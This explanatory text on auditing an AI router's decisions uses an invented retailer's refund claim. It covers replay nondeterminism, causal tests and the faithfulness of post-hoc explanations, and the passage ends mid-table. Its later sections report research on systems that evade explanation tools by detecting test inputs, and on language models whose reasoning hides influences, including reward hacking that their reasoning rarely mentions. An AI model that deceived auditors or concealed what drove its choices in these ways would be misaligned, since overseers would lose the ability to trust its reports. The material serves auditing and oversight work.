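According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a run can be reconstructed exactly only if the code and configuration stay fixed and the software's own steps are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. The record must capture every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The replay software must also check each request against the record before it returns a stored answer.

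Live replays can fail for reasons that are easy to overlook:

- **The model has changed.** If Decision 1 calls a provider's model under a moving alias, the auditor needs the version that the alias pointed to that day, and the provider may have withdrawn it.
- **The load has changed.** A fallback during a busy ten minutes won't recur on a quiet afternoon. The auditor has to mark the large model as unavailable by hand, which requires a record of its availability.
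- **Looked-up data has changed.** A router that retrieves similar past cases will retrieve different ones once someone adds to the store. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, warn of logs that hold a reference to a database entry instead of its value, since another process may update the entry.
- **The log misstates the settings.** Khatchadourian's logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the software had sent no temperature at all, so the models ran on the provider's default.

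A software default can also make a router look stable. When Khatchadourian's program couldn't find a valid decision in a model's output, it filled in the last option on the list without marking the case in the log. A router with the same flaw could choose the refund agent every time it couldn't read the model's reply, and still pass any number of replays.

Deliberate randomness causes less trouble than these faults. Agarwal and colleagues built a service at Microsoft that made choices partly at random, such as which news story to show a visitor. It seeded its random-number generator with each request's identifier and logged the version of the decision rule in force, so engineers could reproduce even the random choices. The researchers write that early in their work with the news site MSN, they found the true cause of a faulty model only after they could reproduce its runs in full.

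### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

A language model can give different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

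The cause begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The same multiplication on the same graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects engineers' common explanation for language models, which is that the chip's many parts finish in an unpredictable order.

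The researchers blame the server's load instead. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. That size depends on how many other people are using the service, which no customer can see or control. When the researchers replaced the relevant low-level programs (kernels) with "batch-invariant" ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

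Besides batching, outputs can vary because servers save time by reusing earlier computation when a new prompt opens with the same text as a previous one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this reuse by sending every request alone, so that other customers' requests couldn't affect the result, and still found that outputs diverged. Language-model routers may be especially affected because they usually open every prompt with the same instructions. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by as much as 16.6 points when only the serving software changed, which is a good reason to log that software's version.

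Fixing the random seed doesn't remove these differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls the random draw among possible tokens, while the differences arise in the arithmetic before that draw.

The two main open-source serving programs now have deterministic modes. SGLang's *deterministic inference* describes a mode that is off by default and also works above temperature zero if the operator sets a seed. vLLM's *batch invariance* describes a similar mode for many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. An earlier edition of the vLLM documentation listed newer NVIDIA chips as a requirement, so chip support depends on the vLLM version.

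These modes slow the service down. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), written by the team behind SGLang, reports a slowdown of about 34%. On a shared server, the slowdown can affect everyone. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single deterministic request cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. Newer designs are meant to avoid this. *CoRun* (2026), for example, pads batches to a fixed shape so that most ordinary kernels give repeatable results.

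A deterministic mode makes a logged decision reproducible only if the mode was on when the router made the decision. An operator might reasonably leave it off in production and turn it on for audits. The replays would then agree with each other, but they wouldn't necessarily match the original choice, which the server made with ordinary kernels and an unknown batch.

Customers of a hosted model usually can't turn on such a mode, and according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), some leading models don't even accept a temperature setting. The paper therefore reports how often replayed actions match the recorded ones instead of claiming that a run is reproducible. It also notes that a local model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. Decision 2 runs on the retailer's own classifier, so it should be much easier to replay than Decision 1.

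A router that writes a page of reasoning before it names an agent has many more chances to diverge on a re-run than one that writes only "refund agent", which takes a few tokens. In the Feynman experiment, no outputs diverged in the first hundred tokens, but that experiment used a single prompt, and other setups vary far more. In Gonuguntla's control runs at temperature zero, one model departed from its own recorded actions in over 90% of cases and another in about half.

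### Small variations near a threshold

A classifier such as the one in Decision 2 writes no text, so variation in the arithmetic can change its score only slightly. That changes the choice only when the score is close to the threshold. Suppose the scores from repeated runs of the retailer's classifier have a standard deviation of 0.002. Claim 4417 scored 0.31, which is 95 standard deviations below the threshold of 0.50, so the noise will never send it to the large model. A claim with an average score of 0.499 is only half a standard deviation below the threshold, and about 31% of its replays would go to the large model.

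For that second claim, "the message was short" would be a poor explanation even if short messages score lower, because the router could have made either choice for the same message depending on how busy the server was. An auditor who changed one word and saw the choice flip would have learned almost nothing, since the choice often flips even when the message stays the same.

### Changing the Polish message

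Claim 4417 is far from the threshold, so a change in the router's choice would be informative. The auditor can lengthen the message, translate it into English, or do both. The table shows the result for each of the four invented routers with indistinguishable logs, along with the condition under which each picks the small model.

| Change to the short Polish message | A: short | B: not English | C: both | D: either |
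|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, still in Polish | Flips to large | Stays small | Flips to large | Stays small |
| In English, still short | Stays small | Flips to large | Flips to large | Stays small |
| Longer and in English | Flips to large | Flips to large | Flips to large | Flips to large |

Either of the first two changes distinguishes router A from router B and directly answers the customer's question. If the router is B, her claim went to the small model because she wrote in Polish, whereas the language made no difference if it is A.

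Changing only the length or only the language doesn't flip Router D's choice, so an auditor who tests one feature at a time would wrongly report that neither mattered. A classifier that sends nearly every refund claim to the small model would produce the same results. To distinguish Router D from that classifier, the auditor has to change both features together.

A trained classifier can behave like router D even if nobody wrote an "or" into it. Suppose the English version scores 0.43, the longer Polish version 0.41, and the longer English version 0.53. Both features lower the score, but removing only one doesn't raise it to 0.50. Auditors should therefore report changes in score as well as flips. They should also test combinations of features, though the number grows quickly. Ten features have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all. A practical compromise is to test all the pairs, then any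 larger groups that someone has reason to suspect.

It is difficult to change only one feature of a text. An English translation will usually differ in length from the Polish original, and it may remove spelling mistakes or make the tone more formal. The auditor can ask several people for translations of about the same length as the original, and add a control group of Polish messages that say the same thing in other words. If 17 of 20 translations go to the large model but only 1 of 20 Polish rewordings does, the language, or something that nearly always changes with it, affects the choice. If 15 of the rewordings also go to the large model, the classifier is reacting to something else in the wording.

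Lengthening the message needs similar care. A sentence about how the item broke would make it longer but also add new facts that could affect the classifier's output. Repeating the order number and delivery address would be safer.

### When either of two reasons is enough

Testing one change at a time is the same as the "but-for" test in law, under which something caused an outcome if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a forest fire to show why this test fails. An arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned without the match, or without the lightning, so the but-for test counts neither as a cause.

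Router D has the same structure. Let *S* be 1 if the message is short, and *N* be 1 if it isn't in English. The router picks the small model when *S* ∨ *N* = 1, where ∨ means "or". Claim 4417 has *S* = 1 and *N* = 1, so:

- changing only the length gives 0 ∨ 1 = 1, still the small model
- changing only the language gives 1 ∨ 0 = 1, still the small model
- changing both gives 0 ∨ 0 = 0, the large model

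In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that deals with such cases. Their paper, available online as *Causes and Explanations* (2013), uses the example of two lit matches, either of which could burn the forest. To test whether one match was a cause, they imagine that nobody lit the other and then apply the but-for test. For router D, the auditor would imagine that the message had been in English. A short message would then have gone to the small model and a long one to the large model, so shortness counts as a cause. If the auditor instead imagines that the message had been long, the same reasoning shows that the language counts as a cause too.

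However, if auditors may imagine any circumstances they like, they can count almost anything as a cause. Suppose another router picks the small model if the message is short, or if the customer has a new account and the large model is busy. A customer with a new account sends a short message while the large model is free. The new account played no part in the choice, but it is a cause under the 2001 definition because it would have mattered if the message had been long and the large model busy. Halpern describes a case with the same structure, in which someone loads a gun that nobody fires. He and Pearl corrected the definition in 2005 to exclude such cases.

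Halpern's 2015 version is stricter. Under it, the auditor may hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. Claim 4417 was both short and in Polish, so under router D changing either feature alone doesn't change the result, and neither is a cause by itself. The cause is the pair, "short and in Polish", and each feature is part of it. Under router C, which requires both features, each one is a cause by itself. The 2015 definition therefore distinguishes the two routers, while under the earlier versions both features count as causes in either case.

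The answer can also depend on the order in which the router's code checks its conditions. Suppose router D checks the length first and looks at the language only if the message is long. In a comparable example from Halpern, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, so her throw is the cause, even though Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If the log records that the length condition fired and the language condition never ran, the auditor can hold fixed the fact that the language condition never ran. The message's shortness is then the cause, and its language is not part of the cause.

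That answer could still mislead the customer. If the retailer told her that the router had picked the small model because her message was short, she might write a longer one next time, still in Polish, and get the small model again.

Researchers haven't settled on one definition of causation. Halpern writes that he knows of no way to argue convincingly that any definition is the right one, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) develops twelve. An audit report doesn't need to choose one. For router D, the auditor can write that the message's length and its language were each enough to send it to the small model, and that changing both would have sent it to the large one. A lawyer or regulator can then apply any of the definitions to that finding.

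### Estimating what another route would have achieved

The tests so far show only which model the router chooses, but the customer cares about the ruling. The retailer can run the large model on a single claim to see how it rules. Doing this for every claim is expensive, and the ordinary log can't replace it because, as *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes, such logs contain an outcome only for the model that the router chose.

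Stored answers help if the retailer has collected every model's answer to the same claims. Gonuguntla considers this method sound for single questions, because the question doesn't depend on the router's choice. The method fails when a router switches models in the middle of a task, because the new model's first action changes what happens next. After early switches in the coding runs, only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps still matched what happened. Predictions from stored runs were also wrong in all five cases where a success occurred or was predicted, but these are the only evidence on outcomes because the models solved very few tasks.

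Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) state in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* that replaying data to learn what a change would have done requires knowing how every step between the change and the outcome works. If some steps are unknown, such as how a customer reacts to a message, auditors can instead choose some routes at random and reweight the results.

Random choice matters because routers, like doctors, don't assign cases evenly. Bottou and colleagues cite a study of kidney stones in which a less invasive treatment succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. Surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). It looked worse overall only because doctors used it more often on large stones, which are harder to treat. In the same way, a router that sends easy claims to the small model can make that model look better than it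 is.

Agarwal and colleagues log four things for each decision: the input *x*, the option chosen *a*, the result *r*, and the option's propensity *p*. They then estimate how any other routing rule π would have performed:

- *V*(π) = (1/*N*) × the sum of *r*ₜ / *p*ₜ over all decisions *t* in which π(*x*ₜ) = *a*ₜ

Here *N* is the total number of decisions. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, keeps only the decisions in which the proposed rule would have made the logged choice, and divides each result by its propensity. Rare choices therefore count for more, which makes up for the similar requests that the router sent elsewhere.

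Suppose the retailer sends each of 1,000 short requests to the large model with probability 0.1 and to the small model with probability 0.9. The large model handles 100 and rules correctly on 80, and the small one handles 900 and rules correctly on 630. Counting a correct ruling as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

- always the large model: (80 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.80
- always the small model: (630 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.70

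Here the estimates equal the plain success rates, 80 of 100 and 630 of 900, because every request had the same propensities. The difference has a *z*-score of only about 2.1, so the retailer should collect more data before it pays for the large model.

The weights are necessary when propensities differ. In the next invented example, the retailer sends half of its Polish claims to the large model but only a tenth of its English ones.

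| Claims | Large model: correct | Small model: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in Polish | 300 of 500 (60%) | 275 of 500 (55%) |
| 1,000 in English | 90 of 100 (90%) | 765 of 900 (85%) |
| Plain success rate | 390 of 600 (65%) | 1,040 of 1,400 (74%) |
| Weighted estimate | 75% | 70% |

The small model has the higher plain rate overall, although the large one does better in each language. The large model's weighted estimate is (300 / 0.5 + 90 / 0.1) / 2,000 = 0.75, which correctly puts it ahead.

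The method can't estimate results for choices the router never made. Claim 4417 had a propensity of 1.00 for the small model, so the log has no large-model results for similar claims to reweight. Very small propensities cause a related problem, since a result with a propensity of 0.001 counts 1,000 times and a few lucky rulings can determine the estimate. Bottou and colleagues reduce this problem by dropping results with extreme weights and reporting how much dropping them could have changed the estimate.

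The log must also pair each propensity with the choice it describes. On MSN, editors sometimes overrode the software's choice of story, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that typical systems record only the editors' choice. A router's fallback can cause the same logging error. If the router picks the large model with probability 0.1 and an outage moves the request to the small one, logging "small, 0.1" would give the small model's result ten times its proper weight.

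These estimates measure how routing affected the rulings but don't explain why the router chose a route. In the first example, a random draw sent the 100 requests to the large model, regardless of their text. The retailer could learn from the weighted estimates that short claims do better with the large model and still not know why its classifier scored claim 4417 at 0.31.

### Testing a router from the outside

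With the operator's permission, an auditor who can't run the router could still send it pairs of test claims that differ only in language. The auditor could mix the pairs in random order, so that changes in load affect both versions equally, and send some claims several times to measure the noise. If the service reports which model answered, the analysis is the same as for a router the auditor controls.

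An auditor who isn't told which model answered may be able to recognise it from its replies. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments in which regenerating a model's output with the same settings reproduced more than 98% of its tokens. Someone with direct access to the candidate models could run the same prompt on each and look for a close match. This works only if the service adds no hidden instructions and the auditor can copy its settings. It also seems less reliable for ordinary prose, where the paper accepts a match of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average match between different providers' models was 0.114, so a different provider's model could pass.

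The auditor can also ignore the route and compare the rulings. Suppose 200 pairs of claims go through the retailer's whole process, and the Polish and English versions get different rulings in 30 pairs. If the English version gets the refund in 24 of those 30 and the Polish version in 6, the *z*-score is (24 − 6) / √30 ≈ 3.3. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the retailer has to account for it. The cause could be the classifier, either of the two models, or the choice of agent in Decision 1.

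Outside tests also examine the current router. If the retailer has retrained its classifier since it refused claim 4417, the tests may find no effect of language even if there was one when the customer wrote. Only the retailer can run the old version, so an outside auditor investigating that refusal has to ask for the replay and check its results against the logged score.

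## Explanations produced after the choice

When a customer asks why claim 4417 went to the small model, the retailer may offer an explanation instead of a set of replays. A software tool can rate how much each word of her message influenced the classifier, and a language model can write a fluent paragraph about the choice. These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate process produces them after the decision. An auditor needs to know whether such an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the choice, or merely sounds right.

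### How attribution tools score a feature

Feature attribution tools score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, work without access to the classifier's internals. Both alter the input many times, record the classifier's outputs and fit a simpler model to them (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*).

Suppose the message in claim 4417 contains the words "zwrot" (refund) and "czajnik" (kettle), and LIME deletes one or both. The scores in this example are invented.

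| Version of the message | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.31 |
| Without "zwrot" | 0.35 |
| Without "czajnik" | 0.29 |
| Without either | 0.33 |

If [word] is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it isn't, a linear formula fits all four scores:

- score = 0.33 − 0.04 × [zwrot] + 0.02 × [czajnik]

LIME would report that "zwrot" lowered the score by 0.04 and "czajnik" raised it by 0.02. Usually no linear formula fits every version, so LIME looks for a simple model *g* that stays close to the classifier *f* for messages similar to the original. It minimises:

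- the sum of π(*x*′) × (*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′))² over all altered versions *x*′, plus a penalty for complexity

The weight π(*x*′) is larger for versions that are more like the original.

LIME can't identify the Polish language as a reason here, because the message is still in Polish after any word is removed. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example of the same limit. If smoking caused a disease but the data recorded only age and blood pressure, an explanation tool might give age as the reason. To test whether language affected the choice, an auditor has to define it as a feature and supply translations.

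SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit. Suppose the features are length and language, and the starting point is a longer English version of the message, which scored 0.53 in the invented replays. There are two ways to get from there to the short Polish original:

- shorten first (0.53 to 0.43), then translate (0.43 to 0.31)
- translate first (0.53 to 0.41), then shorten (0.41 to 0.31)

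SHAP averages each feature's effect over both orders, so length gets −0.10 and language gets −0.12. Together they make up the whole drop of 0.22. In practice, SHAP usually starts from the average output for a set of reference inputs, and the scores always add up in this way:

- sum of all features' scores = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the reference inputs

The choice of reference inputs can change the explanation. If the retailer used only longer Polish claims, and these scored 0.41, length would still get −0.10 but language would get 0. Both calculations are correct, yet the retailer could use the second to tell the customer that writing in Polish hadn't counted against her.

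Even with the same starting point, identical SHAP scores can come from routers that behave differently. Router C picks the small model only for messages that are both short and not in English, and router D picks it for messages that are either. Counting the small model as 1 and the large one as 0, shortness has these effects on the choice for claim 4417:

| Router | Shorten first | Shorten second | SHAP score for length |
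|---|---|---|---|
| C: both | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D: either | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Language also gets a SHAP score of 0.5 for each router. But translating the claim into English sends it to the large model under router C and leaves it with the small model under router D. An auditor with only the SHAP scores couldn't tell the customer which would happen.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result about SHAP and other methods whose scores add up in this way and treat features separately when they don't interact. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, these scores alone don't guarantee better than a random guess about how changing a feature would change the output. A feature with a score of zero may still matter, and increasing a feature with a positive score may not raise the output. The theorem has exceptions,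 such as linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

### Comparing several tools

Auditors who run a second tool to catch a bad explanation may find that the two tools disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

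Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods. They took the 11 words that each method rated most important to a classifier that sorted news texts by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank on both lists. This measure is strict, because two lists of the same words in a different order can score zero. When the researchers ignored the order, one pair of related methods shared 61% of the words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of the most important regions. The other four methods, which use gradients (measures of how sensitive the output is to each pixel), disagreed strongly. The rankings from two of them had a correlation of 0.001, on a scale where 1 means identical. The retailer's classifier reads text, so its results will probably be closer to those for the news texts.

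Data scientists had no good way to settle these disagreements. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, they described an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

Agreement between explanation tools isn't strong evidence of faithfulness either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train a model. Tools can also agree because they miss the same reason. For example, two tools that both work by deleting words would both fail to identify "Polish" as a reason.

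### When the operator wants a particular answer

Bordt and colleagues consider post-hoc explanations, such as those from SHAP, unsuitable for what they call adversarial contexts. A retailer answering a complaint is in such a context because it may prefer an explanation that the customer can't challenge. The context is cooperative when an engineer uses SHAP to repair a classifier, since the engineer wants the explanation to be right.

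Their main reason is that the company can influence the result without falsifying anything. It chooses the classifier, the explanation tool, the tool's settings and, for some tools, the reference data. On a set of diabetes data, two classifiers agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP gave different explanations for a prediction they agreed on. Some tools instead list changes that would have reversed the decision. On a standard set of German credit data, the researchers found more than 100 such explanations for each applicant, from which a bank could pick the least awkward.

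These explanations can also look sensible when the classifier has learned nothing. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast-cancer data to 96% accuracy and another copy on random labels. The SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart.

A dishonest operator can go further. Slack and colleagues built a classifier *f* that judged criminal defendants by race alone. They combined it with a harmless classifier ψ, which used an irrelevant feature, and a detector that recognised the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP generate:

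- if *x* looks like a real case, the output is *f*(*x*)
- if *x* looks like a test input, the output is ψ(*x*)

LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature as most important for every defendant in the test set. The version built to fool SHAP kept race from ranking first for 84% of defendants, or 67% when ψ used two irrelevant features. It also matched the racist classifier's decisions for only 91% of defendants, while the version built to fool LIME matched them for all defendants.

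The experiment doesn't show that any operator does this, but the deception failed when the detector couldn't distinguish test inputs from real ones, so auditors have reason to make their test inputs resemble real messages. Deleting words from a customer's message leaves broken sentences that a detector could probably learn to spot. Complete messages written by people, such as the translations and rewordings an auditor would use for a counterfactual test, should be much harder to detect.

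### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that companies should stop relying on such explanations for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere, because one that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for 100 of every 1,000 claims, and the retailer may not know which ones.

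Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the explanation uses the same features as the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that the software depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Similarly, an auditor could closely predict the retailer's choices from customers' delivery addresses even if the classifier never received an address.

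She proposes interpretable models instead, whose form is simple enough for people to follow what they compute. She disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, and interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data.

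This evidence mostly concerns structured data, such as a defendant's age or number of arrests. A router could use the amount claimed or the type of product in the same way, but a customer's free-text message isn't structured. Rudin believes that some kinds of interpretability are possible for complex inputs too. The retailer could test whether a simple router would match its classifier.

The main reply to Rudin comes from the philosophy of science. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists deliberately use false simplifications, called idealisations, so an explanation can be inaccurate without being deceptive. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that an interpretable model itself simplifies the world it describes. On this argument, people who accept that kind of inaccuracy can also accept a simplified explanation of a complex model.

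The reply works well when people know where the simplification fails. Engineers use a gas law that ignores the forces between molecules, and they know it becomes unreliable at high pressure. They could similarly use LIME to look for likely faults and then test them. But the customer has only one claim, and the retailer usually can't tell her whether the explanation is accurate. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends the methods but acknowledges that pessimism about them now prevails.

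A faithful explanation would also show less than operators may claim. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation matches the model but doesn't show that the model works the way the world does, even if the model's predictions are accurate. If claim 4417 really scored lower because it was short, the retailer would have learned something about its classifier, but it would still have to check whether short claims are easier to decide.

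### Looking inside a router

Researchers who have access to a router's internal numbers can avoid some of these problems. *RouterInterp*, published in October 2026, takes this approach to routing inside a single language model. Many large models contain groups of sub-networks called experts, and a small built-in router picks a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models in the study, each of the 24 layers runs 4 of its 32 experts, for a total of 96 selections per token.

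Despite the name, an expert rarely specializes in one subject. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that one expert could respond to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and herbs and spices. They suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert because the topics seldom occur together and so cause little interference. This may be why earlier attempts to give each expert a single topic mostly failed.

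To find what activates an expert, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They select the 45 features that most affect whether the router picks the expert. For each feature, they collect passages where the expert ran and passages where the feature was active but the expert didn't run. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then writes a description from these examples.

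The study's method for grading the descriptions is its best part for auditors. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads a description and judges 100 new passages, 15 of which used the expert. Each passage has some words highlighted, and the model decides whether any of them fit the description. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's picks that were correct and the share of the correct passages that it found.

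| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp's description | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| List of words that often activate the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp's descriptions are clearly better than a word list but far from complete. In one setup on gpt-oss-20b, only 47% of the passages the grader picked had used the expert, and the grader missed 36% of the passages that had.

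The last row matters whenever an operator reports such a score. Always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67 if half the passages had used the expert. An earlier method's reported scores were above 0.8 on a test balanced this way, but it scored only 0.38 and 0.31 when Lasy and colleagues ran it on their own test. The two tests also differed in how strictly they defined a match, so the balance explains only part of the gap.

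Expert selection happens inside whichever model is already running, so these descriptions don't explain why the retailer's router chose the small model. Nor does expert selection change the name of the requested or responding model in the log. The descriptions cover what usually activates an expert, not why it ran for one particular word. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted service don't have. If a vendor says it can "explain its routing", an auditor should ask which kind of routing it means.

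The retailer has access to its own classifier, so it could try a similar analysis on Decision 2. Lasy and colleagues tested only two fairly small language models, and their results were weaker where the sparse autoencoder reproduced the model's internal numbers less accurately. The grading method is easier to reuse because it works on explanations from any source.

### What a language model writes about its own choice

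A language-model router, such as the one in Decision 1, can write out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before it names an agent. Researchers have repeatedly found that this text leaves out influences on the answer, so it may be an incomplete record of how the model reached its choice.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a bias built into the prompt. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

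The retailer could introduce the same bias by accident. If the first agent on the list is chosen in every example in the prompt for Decision 1, the model may favour that position. Its written reason would probably still be about the customer's request.

Later models reason at much greater length, but their reasoning still often leaves out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) compared models' answers to questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit faults in the scoring of their training tasks. They did so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the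 time.

Models can also contradict themselves without a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and justified each answer, for instance with different facts. This pattern appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. According to tianpan.co's summary of the study, models also sometimes corrected a mistake silently or reached the right answer through plainly invalid steps.

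Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never contradicted itself in one study but failed to mention three-quarters of the hints in the other. The two tests measure different failures, so a low rate of contradiction isn't evidence that a model reports what influenced it. Claim 4417 is much closer to the test with hints, because the question is whether the customer's language had an influence that nobody mentioned.

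All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current models. But there is no good reason to assume the problem has gone away. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

Many customers can't store a model's full reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began giving API customers summaries of their newer models' reasoning instead of the complete text. Anthropic's refusal codes now include one for attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, so asking for the full text may produce a refusal. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can log the full reasoning.

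A summary makes the auditor's task harder because it may leave out an influence that the reasoning did mention. If the summary logged for Decision 1 doesn't mention Polish, the auditor can't tell whether the model's reasoning never mentioned it or the summary left it out. The retailer should at least label the field as a summary, so that nobody later quotes it as the model's own reasoning.

### Asking for the reason first

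The tianpan.co post proposes requiring an agent to state its decision, the main factors and the rule it is applying before the software carries out the action. It argues that a reason written beforehand could have influenced the action, whereas one written afterwards may be a rationalisation.

If the software saves the reason before acting, nobody can adapt it to a later complaint. A program can also check parts of the reason in time to prevent a mistake. If the model in Decision 1 cites a warranty rule that doesn't exist, the program can stop the claim and send it to a person. tianpan.co also recommends separate fields for the factors and the rule, which would let the retailer count how often the model gives each reason and notice any change after an update. However, the model has to generate more text, and each decision takes longer.

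But asking for the reason first changes only when the model writes it. In the experiments with biased prompts, hints and reversed questions, the models wrote their reasoning before their final answers and still left out what had influenced them. The retailer's model could likewise favour an agent because it is first on the list, write "customer asks for money back", and then name that agent.

An operator that adopts the proposal should also have the model list the factors before it names an agent, because text written after the name can't have influenced the choice. The log should label a model's account of itself as a self-report, as tianpan.co recommends.

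An auditor who can rerun the model can test whether the written reason affects the choice. For Decision 1, the auditor would keep the customer's message, replace "customer asks for money back" with "customer's parcel hasn't arrived", and let the model continue. If the model still picks the refund agent in nearly every run, the written reason had little effect on the choice. If it switches to the delivery agent, the written reason does affect the choice, but factors it doesn't mention may too. This test isn't possible on some hosted services, because they don't let customers supply part of a model's answer.

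### Checking whether the reason predicts the router's choices

Any stated reason, whether it comes from SHAP, an engineer or the router itself, should help someone predict how the router will handle altered inputs. The auditor can write down the predictions, run the router on those inputs and count how many predictions were right.

Suppose the auditor tests "customer asks for money back" on 100 altered messages. In 50 of them the customer wants a refund, and in the other 50 she wants a repair or a replacement. The reason predicts the refund agent for the first 50 only. These are two invented results:

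| | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests sent to the refund agent | 50 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Other requests sent to the refund agent | 10 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Correct predictions from the stated reason | 90 | 62 |
| Correct if the auditor always predicts the refund agent | 60 | 60 |

The reason accounts for most of what the router does in the first result, but in the second it is barely better than ignoring the message. An operator who reported only "62% correct" would make the reason sound more informative than it is.

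Whoever makes the predictions should see the stated reason and the altered messages but not the router's earlier choices. Otherwise, they may base their predictions on experience with the router and wrongly credit the stated reason. If two people read a reason such as "the claim looked straightforward" and make different predictions, the reason is too vague to test.

The auditor should also change things the reason doesn't mention, such as the customer's language or the order in which the prompt lists the agents. If reversing the list changes the choice more often than rerunning the same prompt does, the stated reason left out an influence. This adapts the test with hints to a router, and it can expose an incomplete reason that did well on the first 100 messages.

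For Decision 2, the invented replays are enough to compare several explanations.

| Explanation | Longer, Polish | Short, English | Longer, English | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the router did | small | small | large | |
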